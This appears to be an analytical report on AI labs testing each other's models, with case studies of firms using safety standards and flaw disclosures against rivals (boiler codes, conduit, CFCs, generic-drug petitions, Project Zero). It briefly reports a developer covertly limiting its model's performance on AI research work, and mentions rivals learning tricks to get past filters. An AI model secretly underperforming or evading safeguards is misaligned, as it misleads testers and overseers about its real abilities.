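A company that tests a competitor's unreleased model learns how good the next product is and roughly when to expect it, in time to change its own prices or launch date. It also learns which tricks get past the competitor's filters. It collects the model's answers too, which it could use for distillation, training its own model to imitate them at a fraction of the original cost. Testing a model on 300,000 scenarios, as the fellows at Anthropic did, produces 300,000 answers. If the developer has relaxed its external safeguards for the test, some of those answers may be unavailable to ordinary customers.

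Testing a model that is already on sale adds less to what a competitor can learn, since the competitor can buy access and collect answers anyway, although developers' terms usually forbid using those answers to train a rival model. Developers have more to lose from tests before release, such as those Musk proposed. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* revealed that the two companies had discussed a new agreement to test each other's models. They kept unreleased models out of it. According to *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, each company would get access to the other's commercial models through the programming interface and promise not to keep the other's data.

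Developers worry about leaks even when the tester has no model to sell. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI feared outside evaluators working inside their offices could carry secrets to rivals. Precautions under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. But evaluators may need the information a lab most wants to protect in order to judge the risk, and a person familiar with earlier dealings said this could lead to arguments and redactions.

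Restrictions meant to protect a lab's lead can also make its model harder to evaluate. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it limited the model's use for AI research without telling users. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that researchers accused the company of "secret sabotage". *Behold Mythos!* describes the revised policy, under which the model refuses such requests or passes them to a less capable model, and tells the user. An outside tester could have recorded a low score for AI research under the original policy without knowing why. Testers now know about the restriction but still can't measure what the model can do in that area. Outsiders often won't be able to tell whether a developer that refuses access is protecting a trade secret or hiding a flaw.

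### Warnings that speed competitors up

A safety warning can also make competitors work faster. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. By warning the public, Anthropic also showed competitors how far it had got. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this problem.

In the model, a lab tests its own system and may find solid evidence of danger. The lab knows whether its research has reached an advanced stage, but its competitor doesn't. If the lab publishes the evidence, defenders can take precautions, such as patching software. Publication also suggests to the competitor that the lab is advanced, because evidence of danger is more common in advanced projects. The competitor then decides whether to keep to its planned pace or speed up. It gains more from speeding up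 if the lab is advanced but can still be caught. However, the evidence of danger also makes rushing look riskier.

Let q be the chance that a lab with evidence of danger is advanced. Catching up is worth v<sub>H</sub> to the competitor if the lab is advanced and v<sub>L</sub> if it isn't. Speeding up costs c, plus h for the added danger. A warning makes the competitor speed up, at least some of the time, if

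q > (c + h − v<sub>L</sub>) ÷ (v<sub>H</sub> − v<sub>L</sub>).

In Ding's numerical example, v<sub>H</sub> is 10, v<sub>L</sub> is 0, and c and h are both 3, so the threshold is 60%. The condition holds because q is 70%. But the competitor doesn't speed up after every warning unless labs gain a lot from warning. Advanced labs lose more than less advanced ones when the competitor speeds up, so they stay silent more often. If the competitor sped up after every warning, too few of the warnings would come from advanced labs for speeding up to be worthwhile.

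Now suppose a government or foundation rewards labs for publishing warnings. More labs warn, including more advanced ones, which would make each warning stronger evidence of progress. The competitor responds by speeding up more often, and this scares some of the advanced labs back into silence. Both warnings and acceleration increase:

| Reward for warning | Labs with evidence that warn | Chance that a warning speeds up the competitor | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
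|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 4% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 13% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 21% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 38% | 100% | +0.077 |

In Ding's model, a moderate reward for warning makes accidents less likely, but a large one makes them more likely than if nobody could warn. With no reward, warnings always reduce the risk, because a lab that shares in the harm from an accident warns only when the added precautions do more good than the competitor's speeding up does harm. Ding also considers a confidential channel that reaches fewer defenders but that the competitor can't see. At a reward of 3.25, adding this channel cuts the chance that a public warning speeds up the competitor from 61% to about 8% and makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large.

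Ding cautions that public records can't show whether Anthropic's April announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. The model also covers only a lab's warnings about its own work, so applying it to cross-lab evaluation is an inference. A lab that flags a competitor's AI system loses less if others start chasing that competitor, so it has less reason to keep quiet when the competitor is far ahead. Other companies might therefore take the flag as stronger evidence of progress than a lab's voluntary warning about its own work, and be more likely to speed up.

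A warning about a competitor's dangerous capabilities also advertises those capabilities. Findings about weak safeguards are less likely to have this effect. For example, Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek's model refused few harmful requests gave other developers little reason to think that DeepSeek was ahead. A company that only wanted to hurt a competitor would therefore usually do better to publicize its weak safeguards than its dangerous capabilities.

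## How have firms used safety standards against rivals in other industries?

Firms have shaped product rules to suit themselves for centuries. *Rethinking Protection of Competition and Competitors* (Yandle, 2008) gives the early example of Magna Carta, whose standard for cloth matched only the looms of London's weavers. Weavers elsewhere had to change their equipment or stop selling.

Yandle, an economist, calls his account of such rules "bootleggers and Baptists", after laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited from them because legal sellers had to close for the day. Yandle argues that regulation lasts when it has both kinds of supporters. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for a rule, and the bootleggers have enough money at stake to keep lobbying.

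This theory explains who supports a rule, but it can't establish whether the rule is good. Yandle accepts that one regulation can both reduce pollution and weaken competition. The details of a rule are often more revealing than the list of its supporters. For example, Congress once required scrubbers on all new coal-fired power plants, even those that could have met the clean-air target by burning low-sulfur coal. Either method should have satisfied anyone who only wanted clean air, but the producers of dirtier coal needed the scrubbers.

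### Hydrolevel and the boiler code

A heating boiler that runs low on water can overheat and even explode. A low-water fuel cutoff prevents this by stopping the fuel when the water drops too far. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades when Hydrolevel entered it in the mid-1960s. McDonnell & Miller's device used a float that sank with the water, while Hydrolevel's used a fixed probe. Boiling water surges and bubbles, so its level could briefly drop below the probe even when the boiler had enough water. Hydrolevel added a short time delay so that these brief drops wouldn't shut off the fuel.

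In early 1971, Brooklyn Union Gas, a longstanding McDonnell & Miller customer, switched to Hydrolevel, according to the US Supreme Court's majority opinion in *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (Blackmun, 1982). John James, a McDonnell & Miller vice president, also volunteered at the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a non-profit that publishes safety codes. He was vice chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the heating boiler section of ASME's boiler code, which forty-six states had adopted.

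James and some colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, an executive at a boiler insurance company. They decided to ask ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and James and Hardin helped draft the letter so that the answer would be no. Another McDonnell & Miller vice president sent it. ASME's staff followed their normal routine and passed it to Hardin as chairman, so he answered a letter he had helped draft. He called his reply "unofficial", which let him avoid putting it to the full subcommittee. An ASME employee signed the reply without checking its accuracy and mailed it on the society's stationery.

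Hardin claimed in his reply that with a time delay there would be "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level. This doesn't follow, because the manufacturer can mount the probe higher, as a federal appeals court later pointed out. If the water falls an inch a minute and the delay lasts 30 seconds, a probe one inch above the danger line would stop the fuel with half an inch to spare. Dry boilers were a real hazard, but Hardin gave no good reason to think Hydrolevel's device made them more likely.

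McDonnell & Miller told its salesmen to say that Hydrolevel's product failed the ASME code. Hydrolevel found out months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. In June 1972 ASME conceded that the code did not prohibit time delays. But it also "confirmed the intent" of the earlier reply and added a warning about delays that James, by then the subcommittee's chairman, had suggested. Customers continued to resist Hydrolevel's product.

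ASME investigated after the *Wall Street Journal* wrote about the dispute in 1974. It concluded that all its officials had acted properly, without discovering that James had helped write the original question. He revealed this in 1975, in testimony to a Senate subcommittee. Hydrolevel sued within a few months, but before the trial it sold all its other assets for salvage value, keeping only the lawsuit.

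McDonnell & Miller and Hardin's employer, both by then part of the conglomerate ITT, settled for $725,000 and $75,000 respectively. The trial court ordered ASME to pay about $7.5 million. The appeals court upheld ASME's liability but found the damages excessive and sent them back for recalculation. The Supreme Court agreed, by six votes to three, that ASME was liable.

Justice Lewis Powell thought this was unfair to ASME. The society received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and it had gained nothing from Hardin's answer. The companies that did gain had paid far less. Blackmun answered that only ASME could take systematic steps to stop its officials from misusing its name. If ASME were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would be better off knowing as little as possible about what its volunteers did. ASME had already started publishing its replies to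 technical questions, and it found and corrected some errors as a result.

It is hard to say how much this one letter contributed to McDonnell & Miller's success. The company held more than 70% of the market, and in 1973 one of its executives credited James's skill at getting code-making bodies to "'legislate' in favor of M&M products", which he called a planned strategy. He may have exaggerated because he was recommending that the company keep James on, but he evidently expected his colleagues to see influence over safety codes as a commercial asset.

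### Allied Tube and the packed meeting

Nine years after Hardin's letter, another private standards body rejected a product in a vote that followed all its rules. The National Fire Protection Association publishes the National Electrical Code, which many states and cities write into law. Electricians run wires through walls inside a protective tube called conduit, which at the time was mostly steel. Carlon, a subsidiary of Indian Head, made flexible conduit from a plastic, polyvinyl chloride (PVC). In 1978 Carlon asked the association to add plastic conduit to the code.

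The steel companies argued that PVC was dangerous in a fire, but the association's expert panel approved it in December 1979, subject to a vote at the next annual meeting. According to the *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*, Allied Tube, a maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to sign up new members who would outvote PVC's supporters. Allied paid the dues and expenses of 155 people, including employees and sales agents.

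Anyone who had been a member for 30 days could vote. In the Supreme Court argument in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), Allied's own lawyer said that the steel companies' recruits included a sales director's wife and that the companies had 230 votes between them. At the meeting on May 20, 1980, plastic conduit lost by 394 votes to 390. Without those 230 votes, it would have won by 390 to 164.

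Carlon appealed within the association and lost, then sued Allied. The jury found that Allied had "subverted" the association's process and unreasonably restrained trade, and it awarded Carlon $3.8 million. Antitrust law triples such awards, so Allied owed $11.4 million plus legal fees. Carlon had claimed damages only for sales it lost because the market treated the code as a mark of approval, so the award did not cover sales it lost because a state or city had made the code law.

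The trial judge threw out the verdict, citing petitioning immunity, which protects genuine attempts to influence government, but an appeals court restored it. The Supreme Court upheld the appeals court 7–2 in June 1988, according to Ballotpedia's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc. (1988)*.

This case is harder than Hydrolevel's because the safety concern had some substance. Allied's lawyer said both lower courts had accepted that there was scientific evidence of a hazard. The association's directors refused Carlon's request for an interim amendment to the code, partly because they still had doubts about safety. The 1984 code allowed plastic conduit, but only in buildings of up to three stories. Justice Antonin Scalia said during the argument that the jury had found that the steel companies sincerely believed in the danger.

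Allied's lawyer argued that the vote had done some good by forcing the association to reexamine safety. He may have been partly right. If the association had accepted plastic conduit in 1980 without a height limit, builders could have put it in tall buildings, where the association still would not allow it four years later. But the vote also kept plastic out of the low buildings where the association later accepted it. The expert panel might have reached a height limit on its own if the steel companies had spent their money on fire tests instead of membership dues.

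The justices struggled to identify what Allied had done wrong. It hadn't broken the association's rules, and one justice remarked that the same tactics in Congress would earn admiration. Scalia asked whether the steel companies could have shared their information and taken a course in public speaking to make their case better. Carlon's lawyer, Fredric Yerman, said they could, and that they could even publish a joint pamphlet if the data were correct, even if their motive was to protect their sales. He said they could not deliberately submit false data or produce a result that the association would not have reached on the merits.

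Yerman's second line is unclear. Another justice asked about a steel company that only phoned existing members who opposed plastic and urged them to turn up. Yerman said this would probably be legal, although it too could have changed the result. A jury may have to decide such cases on the facts. His concession about accurate data is much clearer, and the Department of Justice and FTC took almost the same position. They wrote that firms could generally give a standards body accurate technical information about a competitor's safety problems without breaking antitrust law.

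### DuPont and the end of CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They seemed unusually safe because they don't burn and are barely toxic. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and break down, releasing chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation, so losing it would cause more skin cancer and cataracts.

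DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, argued against strict controls for more than a decade. In 1975 it promised to stop making CFCs if science showed that they threatened health. In a 1986 position statement, DuPont explained that it had expected any ozone loss to be gradual, so there was "time to develop the needed scientific understanding" before governments did more. It pointed out that measurements showed no persistent change in total global ozone.

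That defense was already getting weaker. In 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey had reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which existing models had not predicted. In 1986 DuPont endorsed international limits on CFCs. The following year, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production by the end of the century. In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

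One explanation for the change is commercial. CFCs were cheap and many companies made them, while their replacements would be harder to make and would sell for more. A company with a good research department could expect a larger share of the new market than of the old one. The threat of American regulation also mattered, because a ban in the United States alone would have hurt DuPont and left its European and Japanese competitors free to carry on. A treaty would bind them too. DuPont told Congress in 1987 that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation", which is compatible with wanting international regulation. The quotation appears in *Du Pont*, a hostile history by the environmental group Greenpeace.

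*Du Pont* also accuses the company of suspending its research on alternatives after Ronald Reagan became president, because it no longer expected political pressure. If so, DuPont could have developed substitutes earlier but chose not to. Falkner (2005) argues more generally that standard accounts of the ozone treaty give governments too much credit, because companies decide which technologies exist and so influence which rules are feasible.

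DuPont's own explanation, which Glas gave on the company's behalf in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, was that its position had evolved with the best available scientific information. The timing in 1988 supports this. On March 4 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, was still resisting calls from US senators to stop production. On March 15 a large panel of scientists organized by NASA reported that ozone had declined over the Northern Hemisphere as well as Antarctica. DuPont announced the phase-out on March 24. Its prospects for making substitutes can't have changed much in those three weeks.

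The scientific and commercial explanations work best together. The evidence made a phase-out hard to avoid, and the prospect of selling substitutes made it affordable. The commercial explanation better accounts for DuPont's preference for a treaty, while the scientific one better accounts for the sudden decision in March. Saying that DuPont had "substitutes in hand" is a slight exaggeration, because it did not yet have a commercial plant for the main replacement in refrigerators.

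The public benefited enormously, whichever explanation is right. *DuPont's Choice* (2026), an INSEAD business-school case study, credits the decision with speeding up the industry's transformation and helping the ozone layer recover. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the Montreal Protocol and its amendments will prevent about 2.3 million skin-cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

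DuPont didn't capture all the former demand for CFCs, either. Some users found they could do without such chemicals. A military center that repaired missile guidance systems had used ozone-depleting solvents to clean parts that had to fit within a few thousandths of a millimeter. According to *Benefits of the CFC Phaseout*, an archived government page, the center almost eliminated those solvents by changing its cleaning methods. The treaty limited the harmful substances but didn't require anyone to buy DuPont's product, so customers could look for something cheaper.

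Among the replacements for CFCs, HCFCs also damaged ozone, though less, and HFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Governments later had to restrict both. Chemical companies had an obvious interest in selling replacements, and that probably influenced what people bought after the ban, but the danger from CFCs was still real.

### Toy testing after the 2007 recalls

In 2007 Mattel, the largest American toy company, recalled more than two million toys because of lead paint, which can damage children's brains. It also recalled millions of toys with small magnets that could come loose. If a child swallows two magnets, they can attract each other through the walls of the bowel and perforate it. Mattel's Chinese suppliers had used the lead paint, but the magnet problem came from Mattel's own designs.

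As the recalls mounted, the American toy industry's trade association asked the federal government to make safety testing mandatory. Consumer groups wanted that too, so the proposal had both of Yandle's types of supporter. Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act in 2008, with one vote against it in the House and three in the Senate. The law tightened the limits on lead and required makers of children's products to have them tested by laboratories approved by the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission.

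The tests were a fixed cost for each product, and small makers often produced many designs in small numbers. A $1,000 test would add $5 to the cost of each wooden truck in a run of 200, and a change of paint or supplier could require another test. In late 2008 a group of small makers formed the Handmade Toy Alliance to campaign for changes. They complained that they were paying for the failures of large companies that imported toys from factories outside those companies' control.

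Small toymakers complained again in 2009, when the Commission allowed Mattel to do the required tests in its own laboratories. The law permitted this if a company's laboratory would protect consumers at least as well as an outside one. The laboratory had to shield its results from pressure by the rest of the company, report any such pressure to the Commission immediately, and let employees report it confidentially. Large toy companies already had laboratories that could qualify, but family workshops did not. In the same year, Mattel paid a $2.3 million penalty for importing toys with illegal levels of lead.

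Mattel probably didn't gain much from the small makers' trouble, although the law looks like a textbook case of raising rivals' costs. Handmade toys were a tiny part of the market and did little to hold down the price of a Barbie. Hasbro, a much more important competitor, could spread the cost of testing over large sales just as Mattel could. A more obvious reason for Mattel and the rest of the industry to want the law was that parents had stopped trusting toys. The testing laboratories also gained, because the law required companies to buy their services.

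The hazard was real, and toy recalls fell afterwards. The Commission counted 172 in the 2008 fiscal year and 34 in 2011, while recalls for lead fell from 19 to 4. Mandatory testing may not explain the whole drop, because retailers had also started demanding more tests of their own, and the number of recalls depends partly on how hard officials look.

The testing requirement was still broader than it needed to be. In 2009 the Commission exempted some materials, such as untreated wood, from lead testing because they were very unlikely to contain much lead. In 2011 Congress eased the testing rules for companies with no more than $1 million in annual sales of consumer products, for items they made in quantities of up to 7,500 a year. These companies still had to meet the safety limits and get outside tests for the most serious hazards, including lead paint. Congress could have written most of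 these exceptions into the original law. Instead, small makers faced about three years of costs or legal uncertainty that did little for children's safety.

### Why the CFC ban turned out better

DuPont probably stood to gain more money from the end of CFCs than McDonnell & Miller made from Hardin's letter, so the size of the commercial interest can't explain why the CFC ban did so much good and the letter did none.

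The evidence of danger came from a different source in each case. University chemists proposed that CFCs destroyed ozone, a British research institute found the damage over Antarctica, and a panel organized by NASA confirmed that it was spreading. None of them sold refrigerants, and DuPont had argued against their conclusion for years. In Hydrolevel's case, the only evidence was a paragraph written by a man who had helped a competitor draft the question it answered. Plastic conduit is an intermediate case. There was evidence of a fire hazard, but the association's own experts had approved the product, and the 230 steel votes added no evidence about PVC.

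DuPont also had less control over the procedure. It could lobby governments, but it couldn't vote on the treaty or decide how to interpret it afterwards. Hardin could issue ASME's opinion almost alone, and Allied could buy enough votes to overrule an expert panel. Both standards bodies had many honest members, but one official or one meeting was enough to bypass them. Stricter rules on the balance of interests in a standards body can make this harder. Mattel's control over its own tests is a milder version of the same problem, because it had to satisfy a regulator first and was testing its own toys rather than its competitors'.

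Secrecy did the most damage in Hydrolevel's case. Customers who read Hardin's reply thought it was the neutral opinion of an engineering society, so they had no reason to look for the mistake in it. ASME could not correct for James's interest when it reviewed the complaint, because it didn't know about his part in the letter. By contrast, anyone who heard DuPont argue about CFCs knew that DuPont sold them and could discount what it said. Disclosure would have helped Carlon less than Hydrolevel, because the votes would still have counted even if Allied had announced at the meeting that it had paid for 155 of the voters.

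An AI lab that publishes a test of a competitor's model under its own name, with enough detail for others to repeat it, is doing roughly what Yerman said the steel companies were free to do. The lab would be closer to James's position if it helped write the standard that the competitor failed, or if its finding was presented to the public as a neutral body's verdict.

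## What happens when firms expose flaws in rivals' products?

Companies that sell prescription drugs, software and painkillers routinely criticize each other's products, and researchers have counted the results. Those counts are better evidence than single cases such as Hydrolevel's, which can't show how often companies make bad accusations or how much they usually gain from them.

### Petitions against generic drugs

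A generic drug is a copy of a brand-name medicine, and it eventually sells for 80% to 85% less than the original. Before a generic can go on sale, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks that it works like the original. Anyone can file a "citizen petition" asking the FDA to act or refrain from acting, and the FDA has to answer. The process was created in the 1970s for ordinary people with concerns about food and drugs. Drug companies use it to argue that the FDA should reject or delay a competitor's generic.

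Feldman, Frondorf and colleagues reviewed all 1,790 petitions that the FDA received from 2000 to 2012 (*Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games*, 2017). They found that 249, about 14%, could have delayed a generic drug. The number of these petitions rose from 2 in 2000 to 31 in 2010, when they made up a fifth of all petitions.

Brand-name companies file most of these petitions, but generic companies file them too. In November 2007 Mutual Pharmaceutical, which already sold a generic version of the blood pressure drug felodipine, asked the FDA to hold back other generics until the agency decided whether labels should warn about certain kinds of orange juice. Mutual relied on a study of Seville oranges, a bitter variety that people mostly eat as marmalade. In the meantime, Mutual could keep selling its own version with the old label. The FDA denied the petition in April 2008.

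The FDA denies most petitions that companies file against rival drug makers. Law professor Michael Carrier and his coauthors, cited by Feldman and colleagues, found that it denied 81% of competitors' petitions against drug companies between 2001 and 2010. From 2011 to 2015, it denied 92% of the type that companies most often use against generics. According to Brookings' *The FDA could do more to promote generic competition*, the FDA denied every petition of above-average length between 2016 and 2019.

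A petition can be worth filing even if the FDA is almost certain to reject it, because the company can profit if the review delays a rival's approval. A drug with US sales of $1 billion a year brings in $250 million in three months. Suppose a three-month delay would save the company $200 million of that. A petition that costs $1 million to prepare then pays for itself on average if it has more than a 1 in 200 chance of causing the delay.

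The timing of petitions also looks suspicious, though some of the evidence is weaker than it seems. Feldman and colleagues knew when the FDA approved the relevant generic for 158 of the petitions, and companies filed 21% of those in the six months before approval. Approval took about four years on average, so only about an eighth of petitions would come that late if companies filed at random times. But some generics were approved much faster than others, and six months before approval is only halfway through a one-year process. When the researchers measured each petition's timing as a share of the approval process, the petitions were spread fairly evenly.

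Carrier's comparison with patents is more informative, because a brand-name company gains from delay only once its exclusive rights run out. Among drugs that were the subject of petitions from 2011 to 2015, 39% had one filed within six months of the date the brand's patent or other exclusivity ended. The FDA denied 98% of these petitions.

Feldman (2020), in *The Burden on Society from Eleventh-Hour "Citizen Petitions"*, estimated what the delays cost. She looked for cases in which the FDA denied a petition and approved the generic within one business day, and the generic went on sale within a week. In such cases the petition was probably the last thing holding the generic up. Four of them, including one involving felodipine, had good enough price and sales data. Those delays totaled 521 days and cost about $1.9 billion, of which government insurance programs paid $782 million.

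Feldman's estimate is probably too high for these four drugs, although she calls it conservative because it leaves out every petition that was only one of several obstacles. The most expensive of the four was AstraZeneca's Seroquel, a psychiatric drug whose market exclusivity ran until March 26, 2012. The FDA approved the generics the next day and couldn't have let them onto the market much sooner even without AstraZeneca's petition.

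### What the 2007 reform changed

Congress tried to stop the abuse in 2007 by adding section 505(q) to the federal drug law. The FDA had to answer petitions against pending generics within 180 days, a deadline Congress shortened to 150 days in 2012. Companies had to certify that they hadn't deliberately held a petition back, and say when they had learned of the problem. The FDA could also immediately reject a petition that a company intended to delay a generic and that raised no valid scientific or regulatory issue.

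As of 2014, the FDA had never used that last power. It said the standard was "extremely difficult to meet" because it had to prove both the motive and the lack of any valid issue. A company with a competent scientist can usually find some issue to raise.

The deadline probably did more. It limited how long one petition could delay a generic, but it didn't discourage companies from filing. In Feldman and colleagues' data, the share of petitions filed in the last six months before approval rose from 17% before the reform to 24% after it. The reform itself may have caused some of this increase. If the FDA answers petitions faster, approval comes sooner after filing, so more petitions fall within those six months.

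The FDA reported that only six of the petitions it resolved between 2008 and 2014 had delayed a generic drug. But it didn't count a delay if the generic wasn't otherwise ready for approval when its response to the petition was due, even if the petition had taken up the time of the generic's reviewers. A company could also file again. According to a Federal Trade Commission complaint, ViroPharma made 43 submissions to the FDA to protect its drug Vancocin, 24 of them connected with a single petition.

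Some petitioners raised valid concerns. In 2005 Biovail, the maker of the antidepressant Wellbutrin XL, asked the FDA to require more tests of generic versions. The FDA rejected most of the petition and approved a generic in December 2006. Patients then complained that Teva's 300-milligram version didn't work as well as the original. The FDA ran its own study and announced in 2012 that the two weren't equivalent. Biovail stood to make a great deal of money from a delay, but it was also right that the generics needed more testing. Few people outside the industry have the expertise to check a generic, so banning petitions from competitors would exclude some of the best-informed critics along with the worst abusers.

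### Google's Project Zero

Project Zero is a Google security team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. When it finds one, it sends the company responsible (the vendor) a technical report and the date it will publish the details. For most of its history, the team gave vendors 90 days. Criminals could use the published details, so a vendor that has not fixed the flaw by the publication date leaves its customers exposed and looks negligent.

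Google's researchers had previously let vendors choose when to publish flaws for more than a decade, according to Project Zero's FAQ (2019, since updated). Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. Deadlines worked better. Of the 1,927 flaws the team counted between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during a 14-day grace period. The team published the other 60, about 3%, before users had a fix.

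Schoen (2022), a member of the team, found that vendors took an average of 67 days to fix the flaws reported in 2019 and 52 days for those reported in 2021. He warned that the numbers were small and that the researchers might simply have moved on to products that are easier to fix. Vendors may also have hurried these fixes because of the deadline and left other people's reports waiting. For flaws reported over the three years, the largest groups were:

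| Vendor | Flaws fixed | Average days to fix | Fixed after the grace period |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Apple | 84 | 69 | 4 |
| Microsoft | 80 | 83 | 4 |
| Google | 56 | 44 | 1 |
| Linux | 25 | 25 | 1 |

Google published these figures, which make it look good. They are accurate but would be misleading on their own, because many of Google's flaws were in the Chrome browser, which it can update quickly. Schoen also compared phones and found no advantage for Google. Flaws in Apple's iPhone software took 70 days on average to fix, and flaws in Google's Pixel phones took 72.

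In January 2015 Google published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. In Microsoft's *A Call for Better Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2015), Chris Betz, who ran the company's security response, described this as "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'". He also thought it would be wrong for Microsoft's researchers to find flaws in competitors' products, set a deadline for a fix and publish before there was one.

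Betz had a good case about those two days, since the fix was already on its way and users gained very little from early publication. A month later Google introduced the 14-day grace period. Without it, the team would have published 298 unfixed flaws over the next decade instead of 60, if vendors had otherwise behaved the same way. But the case for letting vendors decide the timing is much weaker, because Google had tried that and waited months for fixes. Microsoft wasn't neutral either. Errata Security's *A Call for Better Vulnerability Response* (2015) accused it of having forced a self-serving disclosure policy on the industry ten years earlier, when it was dominant.

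Some of the suspicion of Google came from outside the companies it embarrassed. Schneier (2017), in *Google Discloses Details of an Unpatched Microsoft Vulnerability*, supported disclosure deadlines but wondered "what competitive pressure is on the Google team" to find flaws in competitors' products. That October, Microsoft published a detailed analysis of a flaw in Chrome. Sophos' *Microsoft tears into Chrome security as patching feud continues* (2017) suggested that Microsoft might be making the point that Google was criticizing others while its own products had flaws. Google had fixed the Chrome flaw weeks before, so Microsoft had followed its own principle of waiting for a fix before publishing details. If Microsoft was retaliating, it did users no obvious harm and gave Chrome another set of expert critics.

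Project Zero's records provide some evidence of whether it favors Google. It sent 26% of its reports from 2019 to 2021 to Microsoft, 23% to Apple and 16% to Google. On November 3, 2026, its *Reporting Transparency*, a public list of recent reports, showed 44 that were open and not yet overdue. Of these, 33 concerned Apple products and only 3 concerned Google's. That is a heavy concentration on one competitor, although most of the Apple flaws were in related software for handling images. The list also showed six overdue fixes, five of them for Google's own Android or Pixel software.

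The team seems to apply its deadlines fairly, but its researchers are free to choose where to look. People use Google's services on iPhones and Windows computers, so Google has a reason to look at other companies' software even if it has no wish to hurt them. There is no good evidence that the reports have won Google customers.

A bad report to a software vendor also does much less damage than a bad petition to the FDA. The team includes a demonstration of the flaw, which the vendor's engineers can run themselves. If the demonstration fails, they can reject the report. The vendor keeps selling its product in the meantime, whereas a generic drug company can't sell its drug until the FDA decides.

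### Shorter notice periods

Project Zero is tightening its policy. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced in November that the team would publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists, with no grace period. The period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. The team is doing this because language models help attackers find the same flaws sooner and can help turn a newly released fix into an attack almost immediately. Previously, the team waited up to 30 days after a fix before publishing details, so that users had time to install it. Silvanovich thinks this delay now gives people a false sense of secrecy.

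AI has also made the old system too laborious. The team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it can't negotiate with vendors over each one. A fixed date also leaves Google little room to be lenient with itself. The team can still make rare exceptions, and had made ten in about 2,100 cases by July 2025, including a 216-day period for Spectre and Meltdown, two serious flaws in computer processors.

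Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden change could leave users exposed while companies were still learning to work faster. Vendors might also put the team's reports ahead of more serious ones from other people, or give up on deadlines they couldn't meet. These worries are reasonable, since only 19 of the 57 reports from 2026 that vendors had dealt with by early November took 30 days or less. Unless vendors get much faster, the team will publish most flaws before there is a fix.

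Even after a company has a fix ready, other companies that use its code may not yet have shipped the fix in their own products (Willis, 2025). Since mid-2025, Willis's team has therefore announced that it has reported a flaw within a week of doing so, without the technical details. This gives those companies time to prepare and gives attackers very little information.

### Attack advertising for painkillers

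Companies that advertise against a competitor are openly trying to take its customers, so their advertisements are useful for measuring who gains and who loses. In *Push-Me Pull-You*, Anderson, Renault and colleagues watched every American television advertisement for over-the-counter painkillers from 2001 to 2005, recorded which brands each one attacked, and combined this with what the companies had spent.

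In their model, an attack can make the advertiser's brand look better and the target's look worse. The researchers found that a dollar spent on attacks improved the advertiser's own image only half as much as a dollar spent on ordinary self-promotion. The attack also hurt the target more than it helped the attacker, and some of the difference went to other brands that hadn't paid for the attack.

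If a company buys both ads that promote its own brand and ads that attack a rival, its last dollar on each should earn about the same, or it would move money from one to the other. Suppose each earns $1. If the attack ad does half as much for the company's own image, it earns 50 cents that way, and the other 50 cents must come from customers who leave the target. If one in four of those customers goes to the attacker, and each customer is worth the same to every brand, the target must lose $2 for the attacker to gain 50 cents. The other $1.50 goes to other brands, or to nobody if people stop buying painkillers.

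The one-in-four figure is only an illustration. The researchers estimated the real proportions from the companies' spending, assuming that companies choose their advertising to maximize profit. If marketing departments often get this wrong, the estimates will be wrong too. The study also looks at buyers' opinions of a brand's quality, so it can't be used to judge whether the attacks were true.

Still, it is evidence that an attack on one competitor also helps the others. In a market with many sellers, each would therefore prefer that another seller make the attack.

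### Damage to the whole industry

Customers may also lose confidence in the exposing firm's own product. Economists call buyers' trust in a group of companies the group's collective reputation, and one company can damage it for all of them.

After the toy recalls of 2007, the economists Seth Freedman, Melissa Kearney and Mara Lederman compared Christmas sales across types of toys and manufacturers. The types of toys involved in the recalls sold worse than other types. So did infant and preschool toys from manufacturers that hadn't recalled anything. But companies with a recall did not see a disproportionate fall in sales of their other types of toys. Parents seem to have become more wary of certain types of toys than of particular companies.

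Volkswagen's emissions scandal also hurt other German carmakers. In September 2015 US regulators announced that the company had programmed its diesel cars to recognize an official test and cut their pollution during it. On the road, the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. Rüdiger Bachmann and his colleagues estimated that the other German carmakers, mainly BMW and Mercedes-Benz, lost US sales of about 100,000 vehicles, worth several billion dollars, even though they might have expected to pick up some of Volkswagen's customers.

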